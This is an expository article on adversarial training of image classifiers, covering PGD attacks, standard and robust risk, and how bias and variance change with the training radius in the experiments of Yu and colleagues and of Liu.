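# Bias, Variance and the Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off in Adversarially Trained Models

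## Adversarial training, two kinds of test risk, and bias and variance

Adversarial training fits a machine-learning model, most often an image classifier, so that small, deliberately harmful changes to an input do not change the model's prediction. Models fitted this way resist such attacks far better than ordinary ones, but they also tend to make more mistakes on unaltered inputs. Researchers call this the robustness-accuracy trade-off. Bias and variance together make up a model's expected squared error. Bias is the error that remains after averaging the predictions of many copies of the model, each fitted to its own sample of data. Variance measures how much the copies' predictions differ. Knowing which of the two grows under adversarial training helps narrow down the cause of the lost accuracy.

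### Adversarial examples and the size of an attack

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) used numerical optimisation to look for the smallest change to an image that would make a network assign a chosen wrong label. They found a hard-to-see change for every network and image they studied, and named the altered images "adversarial examples". Random noise strong enough to make handwritten digits hardly readable still left about half of them correctly classified, while far weaker changes computed for the particular network reduced its accuracy to zero. Many of the altered images also fooled networks trained on a separate half of the data, so networks trained on different data share at least part of the weakness.

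Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used a linear model to explain why small changes to an image can greatly change a neural network's output. If a score is a weighted sum of n pixel values, moving every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the score increases it by εmn, where m is the average magnitude of the weights. With thousands of pixels, changes too small to see add up to a large change in the score. They argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same to happen.

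Studies of adversarial attacks usually define a small change by a norm ball of radius ε, so the attacker may add any perturbation δ whose norm is at most ε. The ℓ∞ norm of δ is its largest entry in absolute value, so every pixel value may move by up to ε independently of the rest. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, so a large change to one pixel leaves less room to change the others.

Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 lets each value change by at most eight steps, about 3% of the full range. How much change a radius allows depends on the norm. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, have 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in total. If all of them change by eight steps, the total change has a Euclidean length of about 1.74. An ℓ2 ball of radius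 8/255 would allow an evenly spread change of only about a seventh of a step per value.

### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss on n training examples small. Adversarial training minimises the loss after an attacker has done the worst possible damage to each example:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

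Here $x_i$ is a training image, $y_i$ its label, $f_\theta$ the model and ℓ the loss. The training radius is ε, and setting ε = 0 gives ordinary training. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) treated attack and defence as the two halves of this min-max problem and developed a practical way to solve it approximately.

For the inner maximum they used projected gradient descent (PGD). The attack starts at a random point in the ball around the image, computes how the loss changes with each pixel value, and moves every value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss. If the result lies outside the ball, the attack returns it to the nearest permitted point. Then it repeats:

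$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x\,\ell(f_\theta(x^{t}),y)\big)$$

where Π is the return to the ball. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues took seven steps of 2/255 inside an ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255. Seven steps in one direction would carry a pixel value 14/255 away, so the projection does real work.

The outer minimisation uses stochastic gradient descent, the standard procedure that updates a network after each small batch of examples. The only difference from ordinary training is that attacked images replace the originals in every batch. Because each update changes the network, the attacks must be recomputed for every batch. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, justifies taking the gradient at the attacked image if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds for these networks, as Mądry and colleagues acknowledge.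 They instead support the method with experiments in which the loss on attacked training images fell steadily.

PGD finds a harmful perturbation, but not necessarily the worst one, so accuracy under PGD is an upper bound on accuracy against a perfect attacker. The bound may well be fairly tight for attacks that follow gradients. When Mądry and colleagues restarted the search 100,000 times around each of several test images, the final losses clustered closely, with no outliers. Isolated points with much higher loss could still exist.

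### Standard risk, robust risk and the two radii

Once a model exists, there are two ways to score it. Standard risk is its expected loss on fresh, unperturbed inputs. Robust risk is its expected loss when an attacker may first move each fresh input within a ball, knowing both the model and the input. Javanmard and Mehrabi (2022), in *Adversarial robustness for latent models*, write the two for a classifier h, when the loss simply counts errors, as

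$$\mathrm{SR}(h)=P\big(h(x)\ne y\big),\qquad \mathrm{AR}(h)=P\big(h(x+\delta)\ne y\ \text{for some}\ \|\delta\|\le r\big)$$

with slightly different symbols. The attacker may always choose δ = 0, so robust risk is never smaller than standard risk. They call the difference the boundary risk: the probability that the classifier is right about an input and wrong about some point close to it.

The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained at 8/255 classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly, but only 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack of the same radius. For about four images in ten, it classified the original correctly but misclassified a slightly perturbed copy. Their wide network reached 95.2% on clean images after ordinary training. The accuracy loss that needs explaining is the drop from 95.2% to 87.3%, both measured without an attack at test time.

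The radius r in the robust risk is the evaluation radius, which whoever tests the model sets independently of the training radius ε. The two need separate names because a statement such as "error rises with the radius" is otherwise ambiguous. Standard risk is the case r = 0. Mądry and colleagues attacked trained networks at several evaluation radii, and a digit classifier trained at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3 stayed robust up to that radius but lost accuracy sharply soon after. They also attacked the same networks in the ℓ2 norm, which the training had not used.

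### A good fit and a worse prediction

Yu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Generalization in Adversarial Training via the Bias-Variance Decomposition*, trained networks at a range of training radii ε. They found that on CIFAR-10 the networks could reach almost zero error on their own attacked training images, yet their error on clean test images grew as ε increased.

Limited capacity to fit the training set cannot fully explain the loss of accuracy, which appears only on new images. Every clean training image lies inside its own ball, so a network that classifies the entire ball correctly also classifies the image correctly, and the trained network fits both almost perfectly. One might even have expected adversarial training to improve accuracy on new images, since each training image now supplies a whole neighbourhood of labelled points.

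Adversarial training sometimes improves accuracy on clean data. In an early experiment on handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues cut clean test error from 0.94% to 0.84% by adding adversarial examples to training. With a larger network, the average error was 0.782%, compared with 1.14% when the same size of network was trained without them. They used a single-step attack and weighted clean and attacked images equally, so their objective was milder than the min-max problem above. Still, the result shows that adversarial training does not reduce accuracy on every task.

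### Splitting the expected error

Suppose one could draw a new training set T many times and fit the model to each. Write $f_T(x)$ for the resulting prediction at a test input x, a list of class probabilities, and $\bar f(x)$ for the average of those predictions over training sets. The label y is a list with 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. Add and subtract the average:

$$y-f_T(x)=\big(y-\bar f(x)\big)+\big(\bar f(x)-f_T(x)\big)$$

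Now square both sides and average over T. The cross term vanishes, because the test point does not depend on T and the deviations of $f_T(x)$ from their own mean average to zero. Averaging over test points as well leaves

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|y-f_T(x)\|^2=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\|y-\bar f(x)\|^2}_{\text{bias}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\|f_T(x)-\bar f(x)\|^2}_{\text{variance}}$$

Suppose models trained on two different training sets assign the correct one of two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. Their squared losses are 0.02 and 0.50, with a mean of 0.26. The average prediction for the correct class is 0.7, which gives a bias of 0.18. Each model's squared distance from the average prediction is 0.08, so the variance is 0.08. The bias and variance add up to the mean loss of 0.26.

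Bias in this sense is already a squared quantity, and it includes label noise. If two people would label the same blurred picture differently, no average prediction can match both labels, and the mismatch counts as bias. A large bias therefore does not by itself prove the model is too simple.

The same decomposition also applies to attacked test inputs. It then compares the models' predictions, each made at the perturbation that is worst for that model. Yu and colleagues call the resulting terms adversarial bias and adversarial variance, and under squared loss they sum to the robust risk.

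### Interpolation and double descent

A model interpolates when it fits its training data exactly or almost exactly. The interpolation threshold is the lowest capacity at which a growing model does this. Large neural networks interpolate and often still predict well, contrary to the textbook account of bias and variance. In that account, bias falls and variance rises as capacity grows, so test error should follow a U-shaped curve, and a model with no training error should have high test error because of its high variance.

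Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, joined the two observations in one curve. They fitted models with an adjustable number of random features to 10,000 images of digits. Test error followed the U until the number of features reached 10,000, where the model had just enough features to fit every image and was useless as a classifier. Beyond that point the error fell again, to below the bottom of the U, a pattern called double descent. They propose that a larger model has many exact fits available, and the fitting procedure picks one with small coefficients, which tends to be smooth. At the threshold there are hardly any exact fits to choose from, so the model has to fit the data with an irregular function.

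Yang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks*, traced the pattern to variance. As they widened a residual network on CIFAR-10, bias kept falling, while variance rose and then fell. Whether test risk shows double descent depends on the relative sizes of bias and variance. In most of their experiments, bias was so much larger that test risk only declined, and they saw the second descent after adding random errors to the training labels. *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks* (2018) had earlier found that bias and variance both decrease with width, which is consistent with its networks being wide enough to be past the variance peak.

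They also solved a simplified case, a two-layer linear network with a random first layer, noiseless labels and far more examples than input dimensions. Let γ be the number of hidden units divided by the input dimension. For γ up to 1, the bias approaches (1 − γ)² and the variance approaches γ(1 − γ) as regularisation goes to zero. The variance is largest at γ = ½, although the network cannot fit the data exactly until γ = 1. The variance peak and the interpolation threshold can therefore occur at different network sizes, and only measurement can show that they coincide in a trained network.

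Double descent is consistent with the bias-variance decomposition. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), it shows only that variance need not keep rising with capacity. The theory of double descent is rigorous for models such as linear regression and random features, but according to *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), a complete account is still missing.

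Adversarial training fits a network to the attacked training set. A network of fixed size can fit this set when the training radius ε is small, but not once ε becomes large enough. Yu and colleagues define the robust interpolation threshold as the smallest training radius at which the network misclassifies more than 2% of the attacked training images; the 2% is a convention. They regard raising ε as double descent in reverse, since a larger radius makes the data harder to fit, much as a narrower network would. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) accordingly lists their work under a different notion of double descent, based on perturbation size.

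Ordinary double descent, with model size on the horizontal axis, also occurs under adversarial training. *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (2020) derives it for linear models, with a threshold that shifts with ε, and *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) shows it experimentally for wide residual networks. In the latter paper's experiments, robust test performance also gets worse when training goes on too long, which double descent in width does not explain.

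### Should variance fall or rise?

Before the measurements of Yu and colleagues, there were respectable reasons to expect either.

One line of thought treats adversarial training as regularisation, meaning any device that restrains a model from following its training data too closely. Logistic regression, a linear classifier with weights w, offset b and labels y = ±1, makes the point exactly. The worst ℓ∞ perturbation lowers the margin y(w·x + b) by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The adversarial loss is then

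$$\log\big(1+\exp(\varepsilon\|w\|_1-y(w\cdot x+b))\big)$$

The loss now penalizes large weights, and the penalty grows with ε. Goodfellow and colleagues compared this to an ordinary penalty on ‖w‖₁, except that it sits inside the loss and can fade once the model classifies an example confidently enough. Models with smaller weights should depend less on the particular training sample. On this view, variance falls as ε grows, and the drop in accuracy comes from bias.

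The other line of thought starts from a drawing in the paper by Mądry and colleagues, in which a straight line separates two groups of points in the plane. When a square is drawn around each point to represent the ℓ∞ ball, the line cuts through some of the squares, so the boundary has to bend around them. The task was also harder in their experiments, where small networks that learned to classify clean images predicted a single class for every input when trained against PGD. The bends depend on where the squares are, so a different training set would give a different boundary. Variance should therefore rise with ε and account for the lost accuracy.

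Both explanations predict more errors on clean test images, so test accuracy alone cannot distinguish them. Measuring variance can, because the two predict opposite changes in it. Yu and colleagues measured variance and found that neither explanation held over the whole range. Variance rose until about the robust interpolation threshold and then fell, while bias, the larger term, rose throughout.

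## Estimating bias and variance from trained networks

Bias and variance are averages over many training sets, but a researcher usually has only one, such as the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. The usual solution is to split that set into parts and treat each part as a separate, smaller training set. Yang and colleagues estimated the variance of ordinary networks this way, and Yu and colleagues extended the method to adversarially trained networks and attacked test inputs.

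### The split-and-retrain algorithm

The procedure has five steps:

1. Divide the n training examples at random into N parts that do not overlap.
2. Train a separate model on each part, adversarially, at the training radius ε under study.
3. Record the class probabilities that each model gives for every test input. To measure performance under attack, perturb the input separately for each model first.
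4. Compute the variance of the N predictions at each test input, and average it over the test set.
5. Repeat with K different random divisions and average the results. Subtract the variance from the average squared loss to get the bias.

The variance at a test input x is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(x)=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\big\|f_j(x)-\bar f_N(x)\big\|^2$$

where $f_j(x)$ is the prediction of the model trained on part j, and $\bar f_N(x)$ is the average of the N predictions. The parts must not overlap because separate groups of independently drawn examples count as independent training sets. With independent sets and the divisor N − 1, the estimate is correct on average.

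Splitting the training set into more parts (a larger N) gives more models to compare but leaves each model fewer examples to learn from. Yu and colleagues used two parts, so on CIFAR-10 each network saw 25,000 images. Yang and colleagues also used halves in their main experiment and repeated the division three times, so they trained six networks for each network width. Averaging over several divisions makes the estimate less dependent on any one split, but the gain is limited because every division reuses the same images.

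Yang and colleagues checked how noisy the estimates were by applying the method to two separate portions of the data. Averaged over network widths, the two bias estimates differed by 0.6% and the two variance estimates by 3%. These networks were trained in the ordinary way, so the figures may not carry over exactly to adversarial training.

*A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks* used the bootstrap instead, building 50 training sets by sampling with replacement from the original one. Each set is as large as the original but contains only about 63% of its distinct examples, because many are drawn more than once. The sets also share many examples, so unlike disjoint parts, they are not independent.

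In both methods, the training images and their labels change from one model to the next. Some theoretical papers keep the training inputs fixed and average only over random errors in the labels. As Yang and colleagues point out, this divides the same risk differently, so bias and variance curves from the two kinds of study are not directly comparable.

### Why the divisor is N − 1

The two models from the earlier example predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5) for an image with label (1, 0). Their average squared loss is 0.26, and each prediction lies at a squared distance of 0.08 from their mean. The variance is the sum of these squared distances divided by N − 1, or (0.08 + 0.08)/1 = 0.16. The bias is therefore 0.26 − 0.16 = 0.10.

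Dividing by N = 2 would give the earlier values, a variance of 0.08 and a bias of 0.18. Those values would be correct if training could produce only these two models. Here the models are a sample from a much larger population, and the average of a small sample lies closer to its members than the population average does. Dividing by N therefore gives, on average, (N − 1)/N of the true variance. With two models, half the variance is on average counted as bias.

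With N = 2 there is also a simple way to read the bias estimate. It equals the inner product of the two models' errors:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Bias}}(x,y)=\big(y-f_1(x)\big)\cdot\big(y-f_2(x)\big)$$

In the example, the errors are (0.1, −0.1) and (0.5, −0.5), and their inner product is 0.10. The bias estimate is large when two models with no training images in common make the same mistake. If only one of them is wrong, the product is small and most of the loss counts as variance.

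### Adversarial bias and adversarial variance

An attacker now perturbs the image, using the worst perturbation for each model, and the predictions become (0.6, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.8). The losses are 0.32 and 1.28, with an average of 0.80. The average prediction is (0.4, 0.6), the variance is again 0.16, and the bias is 0.64. The attack lowered both models' probability for the correct class by 0.3, so the distance between their predictions did not change and all of the extra loss is bias. If the attack had lowered one model's probability more than the other's, the variance would have changed too.

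For the general definition, let $\delta_T$ be the perturbation within the evaluation radius that most increases the loss of the model trained on T. It depends on the image, the label and the model. Write $g_T=f_T(x+\delta_T)$ for the prediction at the attacked point and $\bar g$ for its average over training sets. Then

$$\mathrm{ABias}=\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\|y-\bar g\|^2,\qquad \mathrm{AVar}=\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_T\,\|g_T-\bar g\|^2$$

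These terms add up to the expected robust risk, which is the expected loss with each model evaluated at its own worst point. The derivation for clean inputs carries over with $g_T$ in place of $f_T(x)$ because, for a fixed test example, each training set still produces one vector $g_T$ and the label y stays the same.

Attacking all the models with one shared perturbation would usually give an average loss lower than the robust risk, because the same perturbation may not be the worst for every model. Attacking each model separately gives adversarial variance two sources. Models may disagree about the same input, and they may also be most vulnerable to different perturbations.

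At an evaluation radius of zero, adversarial bias and variance reduce to the standard bias and variance. The evaluation radius can differ from the training radius, so one set of trained models can yield adversarial bias and variance values at many radii. For these measurements, Yu and colleagues attacked the test images with 20 steps of projected gradient descent, using a step size of 0.15 times the evaluation radius.

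Unlike ordinary variance, adversarial variance can depend on the labels. *Bias-variance decompositions* (Heskes, 2025) defines a "clean" decomposition as one whose variance does not depend on the labels. An attacker uses the label to decide where to push the prediction, so if the same blurred picture had a different label, the attack would change, and the variance might too.

### The version for cross-entropy loss

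Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, which for a single correct class c is −log p(c), the negative logarithm of the probability given to that class. Subtracting the ordinary average prediction no longer splits this loss neatly. A different average does:

$$\bar p(i)=\frac{1}{Z}\exp\big(\mathbb{E}_T\log p_T(i)\big),\qquad Z=\sum_i\exp\big(\mathbb{E}_T\log p_T(i)\big)$$

This is the geometric mean of the models' probabilities for each class i, rescaled so that the classes sum to one. The expected loss then splits into

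$$\mathbb{E}_T\big[-\log p_T(c)\big]=\underbrace{-\log\bar p(c)}_{\text{bias}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_T\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar p\,\|\,p_T)}_{\text{variance}}$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The identity can be checked by substituting the definition of $\bar p$, which turns the bias into the expected loss plus log Z and the variance into −log Z, so the two logarithms cancel. A geometric mean never exceeds the ordinary mean, so Z is at most 1 and the variance cannot be negative.

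For the predictions (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5), the geometric means are about 0.671 and 0.224. Rescaling them to sum to 1 gives (0.75, 0.25), compared with (0.7, 0.3) for the ordinary average. The average cross-entropy loss of 0.40 consists of a bias of 0.29 and a variance of 0.11. For the attacked predictions, the average loss is 1.06, with a bias of 0.97 and a variance of 0.09. The attack slightly reduces cross-entropy variance but leaves squared-loss variance unchanged, which is a reason to check whether a result holds for both losses.

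The formula is a case of a more general result. Pfau (2025), in *A Generalized Bias-Variance Decomposition for Bregman Divergences*, gives a short proof for every loss of the form

$$D_F[y\,\|\,p]=F(y)-F(p)-\langle\nabla F(p),\,y-p\rangle$$

where F is a strictly convex function. The loss measures how far F at y lies above the tangent to F at p. Choosing the squared length for F gives squared loss, and choosing the negative entropy gives the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which equals cross-entropy when the label names a single class. The right average for the predictions is the point whose gradient equals the average gradient. For negative entropy the gradient is a logarithm plus a constant, which explains why the method averages logarithms.

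The choice of average also matters when combining several models into one. According to *A Bias-Variance Decomposition for Ensembles over Multiple Synthetic Datasets* (2024), averaging the log-probabilities preserves the cross-entropy bias, whereas averaging the probabilities can increase it.

To estimate the cross-entropy terms, Yang and colleagues pooled the models from all K divisions, computed their geometric mean, and averaged the divergences from it. They had no counterpart to the N − 1 correction. Because the pooled mean is the distribution closest to the sampled predictions, the estimated variance is too small and the estimated bias too large. When they raised K from one to four, with five parts in each division, the variance estimate rose and the bias estimate fell, but the curves kept the same shapes.

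### What the estimates leave out

The most obvious limitation is that each model learns from only n/N examples, so the estimates describe training on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images rather than the full 50,000. A network trained on all of them would probably have a lower risk, but the method does not measure how much of the improvement would come from bias and how much from variance. The interpolation threshold may also shift, because a network of fixed size should fit 25,000 attacked images more easily than 50,000 and so may keep fitting them up to a larger training radius.

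The variance also includes more than the effect of the training set. Each network starts from random weights and sees its examples in a random order, and two networks can differ for those reasons alone. *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks* separates the sources with the law of total variance:

$$\mathrm{Var}(f)=\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_T\big(\mathbb{E}_O[f\mid T]\big)}_{\text{sampling}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_T\big[\mathrm{Var}_O(f\mid T)\big]}_{\text{optimisation}}$$

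where O stands for the random choices made during training. Its experiments combined ten training sets with ten random seeds, or 100 networks for each layer size. Split-and-retrain with one network per part cannot make this separation, because the data and the random choices change together. *Understanding the bias-variance tradeoff of Bregman divergences* (2022) derives a similar law for losses such as cross-entropy.

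This separation depends on which source of randomness is conditioned on first. Adlam and Pennington (2020), in *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition*, divided the variance into a part due to the data, a part due to the initial weights, and a part that arises only from the two together. The formula above counts the joint part as optimisation, while conditioning on the initial weights first would count it as sampling. In the random-feature model they solved, with ordinary training, the joint part was the one that grew without limit at the interpolation threshold. A variance peak near the threshold therefore does not by itself show that the choice of training images caused it. Testing whether the joint part also dominates in adversarially trained networks would require training networks on every combination of data and seed.

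The label noise inside the bias has a more limited effect. Test sets usually give one label per image, so a researcher cannot measure the noise and subtract it. If three people in four would call a picture a cat and the fourth a dog, even a model that predicts exactly (0.75, 0.25) has a measured bias of 0.375. On clean test images, this noise is the same for every model, so it raises the whole bias curve by a constant and cannot make the curve rise with the training radius. Under attack, the noise no longer adds a fixed constant, because the perturbation depends on the label.

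A weak attack at test time makes the robust risk look too small, sometimes substantially. *Revisiting and Advancing Adversarial Training Through A Simple Baseline* (Liu, 2023) gives an example on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. A standard adversarially trained network had a robust accuracy of 52.06% under ten-step PGD but 47.88% under AutoAttack, a stronger combination of four attacks. Another network, trained with a method that rescales its raw class scores, reached 58.80% under PGD but only 46.38% under AutoAttack, so PGD alone would have ranked the two networks in the wrong order. The separate effects on bias and variance are harder to determine. If a weak attack fails equally on every copy of a model, it mostly makes the bias look too small. If it succeeds on some copies and fails on others, it can add variance that a perfect attack would remove. Standard bias and variance are unaffected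 because they involve no attack at test time.

Finally, squared loss differs from the error rate, which counts each prediction as right or wrong. Heskes proves that the error rate has no clean decomposition into bias and variance. *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks* shows that the error rate is at most four times the squared loss, but a large squared loss does not imply many errors. For example, if every copy of a model lowers its probability for the correct one of two classes from 0.9 to 0.6, the bias rises from 0.02 to 0.32 but the number of errors stays the same.

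Variance depends on confidence in a similar way. Two models that predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) have a variance of 0.64, while two that predict (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) have a variance of only 0.04, even though the models in each pair choose different classes. A fall in variance at large training radii could therefore mean that the models agree more often, or only that their probabilities have become less extreme. Plotting the error rate beside bias and variance shows whether accuracy falls when bias rises, but telling apart the two explanations for a fall in variance also requires counting how often the models choose different classes.

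## How bias and variance change with the radius in image classifiers

### The 2021 sweep

Most of the measurements on this question come from one set of experiments, in which Yu and colleagues trained classifiers at a series of radii, applied split-and-retrain at each radius, and scored the networks on clean test images. Their main experiment used CIFAR-10 and WideResNet-28-10, a residual network with 28 layers and ten times the usual number of channels per layer. The radius ran from 0, which is ordinary training, to 20/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. At 20/255, every colour value may shift by almost 8% of its full range, which is 2.5 times the shift allowed at 8/255, the usual radius for this dataset.

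Two further experiments tested radii up to 16/255. One trained PreActResNet-18, an 18-layer network, on CIFAR-100, which has pictures of the same size in 100 classes. The other trained a ResNet-18 on ImageNet10, ten classes from the large photograph collection ImageNet. The networks trained for 200 epochs, or passes through the training data, against a ten-step PGD attack.

Such a sweep takes a lot of computation. A ten-step attack computes ten gradients for every batch before the one that updates the network, so training takes roughly eleven times as much computation as ordinary training. Each radius also requires training at least two networks. On CIFAR-100, Liu needed 10.3 hours to train a single ResNet-18 against a multi-step attack, compared with 2.0 hours against a one-step attack, and WideResNet-28-10 is a much larger network. This may be one reason why few later studies seem to have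 repeated the whole sweep.

### What happened to the two terms

Bias rose steadily with the training radius. Networks trained on separate sets of images therefore increasingly made the same mistakes, or at least shared a loss of confidence in the correct class. At large radii, much of the error thus depends little on which images were in the training set.

As the radius grew, variance rose and then fell. A decision boundary that bends around individual images may explain the rise at small radii, and regularisation may explain the fall at large ones, but the change from rising to falling would still need explaining.

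The change came near the robust interpolation threshold, but the evidence doesn't show that the two coincide exactly. A cut-off other than 2% training error would move the threshold, and a sweep can locate a peak only as finely as the spacing of the radii it tries. Still, the peak and the threshold were close together on datasets with different numbers of classes and image sizes, which suggests that the peak is related to fitting the training data.

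Finally, bias was the larger term. This limits what could be gained by combining networks. If m networks each learn from their own independent training set, the expected squared loss of their average prediction is

$$\text{bias}+\frac{\text{variance}}{m}$$

With many networks, only the bias remains. Averaging could remove the smaller part of the risk at best.

A term's size does not determine how much it contributes to the *increase* in risk, though. Below the variance peak, both terms rise with the radius, so variance accounts for some of the added error. Beyond the peak, variance falls, so any further increase in risk must come from bias. Yu and colleagues plot their results as curves without giving numerical values, so the exact shares at small radii are unclear.

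The peak in variance is easy to miss because bias dominates the risk, which is the sum of the two. Past the threshold, bias rose faster than variance fell, so the risk kept increasing with the radius. A plot of test error alone would show this increase but not the fall in variance.

Yu and colleagues use the four findings to test proposed explanations of the lost accuracy. The fall in test accuracy is the easiest part to predict. An explanation should also predict that bias keeps rising and that variance peaks at about the point where the model stops fitting its attacked training data.

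### Other norms, losses and test images

Yu and colleagues found the same shapes when they repeated the measurement with ℓ2 attacks and again with cross-entropy loss, which suggests that the pattern is not specific to ℓ∞ attacks or squared loss. Neither check rules out the possibility that variance falls only because the predicted probabilities become less extreme.

Corrupted images gave a different result. CIFAR-10-C consists of the CIFAR-10 test images with 15 kinds of corruption, grouped into noise, blur, weather effects and digital artefacts, none of which are chosen to fool a particular network. Yang and colleagues had already tested ordinarily trained networks on it and found that both bias and variance were higher than on clean images, with bias accounting for most of the extra risk.

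When Yu and colleagues tested their adversarially trained networks on the same images, small training radii gave lower bias and variance than ordinary training, so the networks' predictions matched one another and the labels more closely. On clean images, the same radii raised both bias and variance. A likely reason for the improvement on corrupted images is that much of the damage in CIFAR-10-C consists of small changes spread over the whole picture. A network trained to resist small worst-case changes should also be less affected by small accidental ones.

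Liu's accuracy figures are consistent with this. In a comparison of ResNet-18 networks, ordinary training reached 95.1% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 74.6% on corrupted ones. Adversarial training with small ℓ∞ perturbations reached 93.3% and 82.7%, about two points lower on clean images and eight points higher on corrupted ones. With small ℓ2 perturbations, it reached 93.6% and 83.4%. The steady rise in bias therefore applies to test images of the same kind as the training images, and does not show that adversarial training harms predictions on every set of images without an attacker.

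### When the test images are attacked too

The results so far use an evaluation radius of zero. Yu and colleagues also measured adversarial bias and adversarial variance at several evaluation radii, generating attacks separately for each network. At a small evaluation radius, adversarial bias rises with the training radius, much as standard bias does. At larger evaluation radii, it instead falls as the training radius increases. Adversarial variance stays small compared with adversarial bias.

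The left end of the curve, where the training radius is zero, explains the reversal. An ordinarily trained network has a low bias on clean images, but under a strong attack it and its copies give wrong answers with high confidence. Its adversarial bias is therefore close to 2, the largest value that squared loss allows, and has almost no room to rise as the radius grows. Training at a larger radius still makes the network somewhat worse on images it would have classified correctly anyway, but the protection against the attack far outweighs this.

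At an intermediate evaluation radius, adversarial bias should fall and then rise as the training radius grows. The smallest training radius is therefore best for standard risk, while a substantial one is best for robust risk if the attack is strong. Whether bias rises with the training radius depends on how the networks are tested, even when the networks are the same.

Liu later also measured adversarial bias, always at an evaluation radius of 8/255. For networks trained with cross-entropy, it fell quickly over the smallest training radii and then levelled off. This agrees with the falling curves of Yu and colleagues and suggests that training at small radii already provides most of the protection, as measured by bias at that evaluation radius.

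The adversarial variance did not have to be small, because each network faces a perturbation made specially for it, and separate attacks need not lead to the same wrong class. Suppose attacks on an image of a cat make two networks fully confident in a wrong class, so that each has a squared loss of 2. If both choose "dog", the bias is 2 and the variance is 0. If one chooses "dog" and the other "frog", the bias is 1 and the variance is 1. A variance that stays small beside a large bias therefore means that the attacked networks mostly make the same mistakes, unless they have too little confidence in any class to disagree strongly. Shared mistakes would fit with the early finding that adversarial images made for one network often fool another trained on different data.

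### A second sweep, with two training losses

Liu varied the training radius from 1/255 to 20/255 for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and split the training data into two halves as Yu and colleagues had done. The paper's main purpose was to promote a training recipe, so the sweep compares two losses. One was ordinary cross-entropy. The other was a rescaled square loss, which acts on the network's raw class scores before they become probabilities:

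$$L=k\,(f_y-M)^2+\sum_{j\ne y}f_j^2$$

Here $f_y$ is the score of the correct class, and the other $f_j$ are the scores of the remaining classes. The loss pulls the correct score towards a target M and the others towards zero. The parameter k sets the weight of the correct class.

With cross-entropy, the sweep repeated the earlier result on clean images, with bias rising throughout and variance rising and then falling. This is useful support for the shape of both curves because a different researcher ran the sweep on a smaller network. It does not confirm where variance peaks, because Liu compares the shape with the earlier finding but does not relate the peak to the error on attacked training images.

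With the rescaled loss, by contrast, Liu found that bias changed little over the whole range of radii and variance was extremely low, on both clean and attacked images. Taken at face value, this suggests that changing the loss can remove the variance peak. Yu and colleagues do not name the loss they used to train their networks, so their experiment cannot be matched directly to either of Liu's two.

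The flat curves may largely reflect low confidence, which is a reason to interpret them cautiously. Liu notes that the rescaled loss keeps the scores small and that the full recipe tends to lower the network's confidence in the true class. If the target M were 1 and a softmax converted the scores into probabilities, a network that hit its targets exactly in a ten-class problem would give its chosen class a probability of only 0.23 and every other class 0.085. Two such networks that chose different classes for the same picture would have a variance of about 0.02, compared with 1 for two fully confident networks that disagreed.

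Bias shrinks in the same way. With those probabilities, a correct answer has a squared loss of 0.66 and a wrong one 0.95, so if accuracy fell by 20 percentage points, the average loss would rise by only about 0.06. With fully confident networks, it would rise by 0.4. The effect depends on M. With a target of 5, the chosen class would already get a probability of 0.94, and little of the flattening would remain. The example therefore shows only a possible cause.

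Liu's accuracy figures show that flat curves need not mean a better classifier. In the sweep, networks trained with the rescaled loss were consistently more accurate under attack but slightly less accurate on clean images than those trained with cross-entropy. Clean accuracy should have improved if variance had been a large part of the error on clean images and the rescaled loss had nearly eliminated it without raising bias. In a separate comparison at a training radius of 8/255, the rescaled loss did give higher clean accuracy, but only by 2.4 percentage points (84.9% to 82.5%). Counting how often pairs of networks choose different classes would show whether the rescaled loss removes the disagreement between them or only makes it look small.

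Liu infers from these plots that a robust model should have low variance and a small gap between its bias on clean images and its bias on attacked ones. Even together, these properties are not enough, because a useless network that returns the same ten probabilities for every image has no variance and no gap.

Liu's account of adversarial variance is also hard to interpret. For cross-entropy, the paper likens the adversarial variance curve to the curve for bias on clean images, which rises. It later describes adversarial bias and adversarial variance as both falling when the training radius increases. These statements cannot both describe the whole variance curve, so Liu's sweep is better evidence about adversarial bias than about adversarial variance.

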